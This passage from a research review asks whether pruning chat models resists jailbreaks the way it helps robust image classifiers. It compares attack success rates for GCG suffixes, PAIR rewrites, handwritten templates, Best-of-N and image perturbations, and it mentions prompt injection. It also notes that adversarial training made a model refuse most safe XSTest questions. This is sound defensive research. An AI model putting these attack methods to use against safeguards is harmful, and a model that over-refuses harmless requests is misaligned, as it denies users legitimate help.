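Image classifiers and chat models also differ in how the defended behaviour relates to the main task. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the classifier's main task, so a pruning score that protects that task protects at least part of what the attacker wants to break. In a chat model, refusal is separate from the ability to answer. Su and colleagues assume that a model can still produce harmful answers it learned before safety training. From this and their other assumptions, they prove a lower bound on the chance that a jailbreak exists. Pruning could make a chat model safer by deleting some of that harmful knowledge, whereas an image classifier has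 no equivalent knowledge to delete.

### Why a bound on small changes does not cover a rewritten prompt

A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, so researchers can measure small changes to a prompt much as they do for an image. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and the embeddings of different tokens are perpendicular. Replacing one token then moves the prompt by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Consider three prompts, counting each word as one token and ignoring capital letters:

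- Tell me how to kill this process
- Tell me how to kill this person
- Please tell me how to kill this person

The first two requests differ in one position, so they are 1.41 apart. Adding "please" shifts every later word by one position. All seven original positions then hold a different word, so the distance is at least $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$. By this measure, the harmful request is closer to a harmless one than to its polite version.

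Now suppose the model computes a refusal score and refuses when the score is positive. To give the harmful request a score of 2 and the harmless one a score of −2, it has to change the score by 4 over a distance of 1.41. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least 2.83, which guarantees refusal only within $2/2.83 \approx 0.71$ of the harmful prompt. In general, if the score is $m$ on one prompt and $-m$ on the other, and the prompts are $d$ apart, the guaranteed radius is

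$$\frac{m}{L} \le \frac{d}{2}$$

Pruning may reduce $L$, but it can't extend the guarantee past half the distance between a harmful prompt and the nearest harmless one unless the model stops distinguishing them. In the example, half that distance is too small to cover replacing a single word. This limit isn't a problem for images, because photographs of different classes nearly always differ at some pixel by much more than twice the usual perturbation budget.

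*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar sensitivity to wording in a real model. Other researchers had trained a version of Zephyr 7B, a chat model, to resist GCG suffixes. It refused a harmful request and a harmless one when they began with "Tell me", but answered both when they began with "Could you please".

### Pruned text classifiers under word substitution

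BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers fine-tune for a single task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. TextFooler attacks such classifiers by finding the words that most affect the prediction and replacing them with synonyms until the label changes. The attacker wants a wrong label, as in an attack on an image classifier, but has to change whole words, as in a jailbreak.

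Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, tested BERT on whether one sentence follows from another. The dense model kept 8.1% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Removing 45% of its attention heads raised accuracy under attack to 9.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9%. When they fine-tuned the pruned model again, clean accuracy rose to 83.2% and accuracy under attack fell to 7.2%, below the dense model's. They suggest that compression acts as a regularizer and that more fine-tuning lets the model overfit again.

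Quantizing the model to eight bits had a far larger effect, raising accuracy under attack to 40.2%, but further fine-tuning cut that accuracy to 7.1%. Quantization may have made the model more robust, or rounding could have interfered with the attack. TextFooler chooses words by how they change the model's confidence, so it would get less guidance if rounding hid small changes. This would resemble gradient masking, even though TextFooler uses no gradients. Testing the quantized model on adversarial sentences made for the dense model would help show which explanation is right.

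Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for subnetworks of BERT that resist attack. They trained the mask against a gradient-based attack, as HYDRA does, but the attack perturbed word embeddings instead of pixels. They then fine-tuned the remaining weights in the ordinary way. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and news topics (AG News), with each pruned network's sparsity in brackets.

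| Network | IMDB (20%) | AG News (40%) | SST-2 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12.2 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Dense, adversarially trained | 27.2 | 24.3 | 14.4 |
| Magnitude pruning | 7.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Random pruning | 7.4 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Mask trained against attacks | 55.6 | 28.5 | 26.7 |

Ordinary pruning made BERT easier to fool on all three tasks, even at these moderate sparsities. Training the mask against attacks made BERT much harder to fool. When Zheng and colleagues trained the mask without attacks, accuracy under TextFooler was only 5.4%, 8.8% and 3.5%, so the gain came from the attacks used in training and not from sparsity alone.

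Another of their controls suggests that some of BERT's original weights are harmful in themselves. They kept the network dense but randomly reinitialized the weights that the mask would have deleted. After longer fine-tuning, for ten epochs, this network reached 27.5% on SST-2, slightly above the sparse network's 26.7%. On the other two tasks, it beat the original dense model but not the sparse one. So deleting the weights wasn't always necessary to get the benefit.

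As sparsity increased, robustness rose to a peak and then fell faster than clean accuracy did. Guo's group found the same pattern in image classifiers. The table shows the most robust sparsity for each task, so the gains look somewhat larger than a developer should expect.

The text-classifier study closest to the 2024 chat-model experiment is by Li, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Pruning*, because their method also avoids retraining. It deletes the weight $w_p$ with the smallest value of

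$$\frac{w_p^2}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

where $X$ holds a layer's inputs for a small sample of text. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this score is $w_p^2\,\|X_p\|^2$, the square of Wanda's. Unlike Wanda, the method also adjusts the other weights after each deletion, so that the layer's output stays close to the dense model's.

The starting point was a dense model made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of BERT, which was already more robust than an ordinary one. The table gives its percentage accuracy under TextFooler attacks at each sparsity.

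| Sparsity | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.4 | 48.5 | 44.4 |
| About 30% | 42.3 | 48.6 | 57.3 |
| 50% | 43.1 | 48.5 | 53.2 |
| 87.5% | 37.6 | 41.3 | 35.6 |

Moderate sparsity helped on two tasks and made no difference on the third, while the heaviest pruning was worse than the dense model on two of the three. At 50% sparsity, clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.4% to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack rose by much more. Magnitude pruning with retraining, applied to the same dense model at the same sparsity, gave only 4.8% accuracy under attack on SST-2. As in chat models, which weights were deleted and how the remaining ones were handled mattered far more than how many were deleted.

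*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) suggests that ordinary pruning might hurt by making models rely more on shortcuts. The study tested BERT without an attacker, on sentence pairs written to defeat shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. Deleting 20% of the weights left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged (84.2% before and 84.4% after), but accuracy on these pairs fell from 59.8% to 55.5%. At 60% sparsity it was 52.8%, close to guessing.

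If pruning has the same effect on chat models, a pruned model may rely more on alarming words to decide whether to refuse. It would then refuse more requests that state their purpose plainly, including those inside a template, but also more harmless requests that sound dangerous. It would still be easy to fool by rephrasing. This could explain the gain Hasan and colleagues found, and their tests could not have detected the drawbacks.

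### Training against embedding perturbations

None of the text-classifier studies tested refusal. Research on adversarial training for chat models does, and it shows how far robustness to small changes extends. Xhonneux and colleagues let an attacker add a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request $x$. The attacker chooses the vectors that make a harmful answer most likely, and the training then reduces

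$$-\log \frac{p(\text{refusal} \mid E(x)+\delta)}{p(\text{harmful answer} \mid E(x)+\delta)}, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings. They set $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. If embeddings were perpendicular as in the earlier example, replacing a token would move its embedding 14 to 28 times as far. The attacker can use PGD directly because embeddings are continuous, and the whole training run took about 299 times less computation than training against GCG.

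Training on the perturbed vectors made all five of their models more resistant to text attacks on average, even though these vectors usually correspond to no real token. Gemma, one of the five, became no more robust when they fine-tuned it without the perturbations, so the gain didn't come from the additional training on refusals alone. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and to GCG, though their p-value (0.0075) fits a comparison of only four models.

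*MixAT* (2025), which combines embedding perturbations with paraphrased requests, directly compares the two kinds of training. The table shows the attack success rates it reports for Llama 3 8B on 40 HarmBench requests, in percent. The last column gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded.

| Trained on | GCG | Handwritten templates | PAIR | Any attack |
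|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.5 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| Embedding perturbations | 7.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrases | 52.5 | 40.0 | 22.5 | 70.0 |
| Both combined | 22.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 25.0 |

Embedding perturbations protected the model against suffixes but not against PAIR, which rewrites the request. Paraphrases did the reverse. Each request accounts for 2.5 points, so small differences mean little, but these differences are too large to be noise.

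The result for handwritten templates is the best evidence that vision-style robustness could matter for the 2024 pruning study, which also used handwritten templates. The templates' success rate fell from 82.5% to 5.0%, although the training included no templates. But after the same training, the model answered 48.4% of the questions in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 98.0%. Some of the protection against templates may therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general.

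Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found the same boundary with a different attack. They started with a harmful answer and used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position, to write a natural-sounding prompt for it. On Llama 3 8B, embedding-space training reduced GCG's success rate from 39% to 4%, but reduced that of the natural prompts only from 98% to 88%. PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 13%, unlike in the MixAT tests. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues did not limit the size of the perturbations during training.

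Training on the natural prompts reduced those prompts' success rate to 23%, but an attack called Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered prompts, still worked 88% of the time. Combining the natural prompts with embedding perturbations cut Best-of-N's success rate to 0%, while the natural prompts still worked 32% of the time. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues conclude that a model has to resist the worst small change to each prompt and also learn from a wide enough range of prompts. The vision results on sparsity mostly concern small changes.

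Robustness to embedding changes doesn't always carry over even to similar text attacks. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing for someone else. After training on fixed examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 1.8%. Adding embedding perturbations to the training, in six different ways, raised the rate to between 2.2% and 7.0%.

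Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain the successes. They studied a simplified transformer that reads worked examples of a linear regression and predicts the next answer, while an attacker alters the last few examples. They proved an upper bound on the attacked model's error that falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. This makes it plausible that robustness to embedding perturbations transfers to suffix attacks, but their model has no softmax in its attention, its task does not involve refusing requests, and the theory covers only changes to a suffix of the input.

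According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that training on suffixes of one length also protects against quadratically longer ones. So the protection can extend well beyond the changes seen in training, as long as the attacker uses the same kind of change.

### Images given to chat models

Many chat models also accept images, and the vision results apply most directly to attacks through those images. An attacker can use PGD to adjust the pixels until the model is likely to begin a harmful answer. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values to adjust, about 110 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

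No one appears to have published a test of how pruning an image encoder's weights affects such attacks. The closest results come from LLaVA models, but Si and colleagues pruned only the language part, and the 2026 study of attention sharpness deleted image tokens instead of weights.

Going by the vision evidence, a test would probably find that an image encoder without adversarial training has almost no robustness at the usual perturbation budget, so pruning could at best make the attacker use a somewhat larger perturbation. Concentrating the encoder's weight in a few rows would probably make the attack easier, as it did in the two image transformers described earlier.

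Even with images, a perturbation budget makes sense only when the attacker has a reason to hide the change. Someone who posts an altered photograph online, hoping another person's assistant will read it, has such a reason. A user attacking their own assistant doesn't, and can upload any image, including one with the harmful request printed on it. A useful experiment would attack the dense and pruned encoders with altered photographs at several budgets and then with ordinary pictures of text, since pruning might help only against the altered photographs.

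### The case for transfer and the case against

Every prompt, however it is written, reaches the model as embeddings and passes through layers of weights. If pruning makes those layers less sensitive, it could weaken attacks that depend on precise token choices. Results from embedding-space training show that this kind of robustness can reduce the success of both suffixes and handwritten templates. In BERT, as in image models, robustness can rise and then fall as sparsity increases.

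However, the argument that pruning protects against jailbreaks assumes that it makes a chat model less sensitive to embedding changes, and nobody has shown that Wanda does this. Light pruning may barely affect this sensitivity, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. Even when adversarial training did reduce it, rewritten prompts often still worked as jailbreaks.

Researchers could run a small experiment to test whether the vision explanation applies to jailbreaks. For each harmful request that Llama-2 Chat refuses, they could find the smallest embedding perturbation that makes it comply, before and after pruning. If the pruned model needs a larger perturbation than the original at 20% attention sparsity and a smaller one at 30%, that would be good evidence for the vision explanation. If pruning doesn't change the size, the extra refusals must have another cause.

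The grades below separate attacks that search for particular tokens, such as GCG, from attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR.

| Vision finding | Token-level attacks | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks mislead | Likely | Likely |
| Over-pruning hurts | Likely | Likely |
| Retraining matters | Likely | Likely |
| Moderate sparsity helps | Possible | Unlikely |
| Structured sparsity creates sensitive directions | Possible | Unlikely |

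The finding that **weak attacks overstate robustness** should carry over to jailbreaks, because a failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists, whatever the size or kind of change. The problem is worse for language, since no standard set of attacks covers the possible prompts the way AutoAttack covers small changes to an image. GCG succeeded only 4% of the time against the Llama 3 model trained by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, but another attack reached 88%.

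The finding that too much pruning reduces robustness should carry over, because deleting enough weights eventually damages any learned behaviour, including refusal. The sparsity at which the damage begins will not carry over, since robust CIFAR-10 classifiers can lose 90% of their weights with little harm, while Llama-2 Chat refused less after losing about 10% of the weights in its blocks.

**The effect of retraining depends on the training data.** Fine-tuning on adversarial images restores much of the robustness that an image classifier loses to heavy pruning, but ordinary fine-tuning made pruned BERT easier to fool. A pruned chat model retrained only on ordinary text will probably recover its abilities better than its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Adding examples of refused jailbreak prompts would probably help, but the model might also refuse more harmless prompts.

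The finding that **moderate sparsity improves robustness** is disputed even for images, and magnitude pruning results in BERT contradict it. The best support from text comes from Li and colleagues, who used a pruning method similar to Wanda without retraining. A small benefit is therefore possible against suffixes and fixed templates, but unlikely against rewritten prompts. Sparsity is proposed to work by making models less sensitive to small input changes, and in the MixAT tests PAIR, which rewrites prompts, still succeeded about 70% of the time after models were trained specifically to resist such changes.

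**Structured sparsity creates sensitive directions.** *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* also links these directions to universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many images. The closest counterparts in language are GCG suffixes that work on many requests. Fu and Wang's bound adds some indirect support because it favours an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. In tests on six language models, a training penalty that made these values more equal improved the balance between jailbreak resistance and usefulness.

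An attacker working with text can't move freely along a sensitive direction, because only certain embeddings correspond to tokens, and a rewritten prompt doesn't need a sensitive direction. Removing attention heads slightly improved BERT's resistance to word substitution before further fine-tuning. Removing whole layers reduced refusals in chat models, but losing part of the refusal mechanism would explain that just as well.
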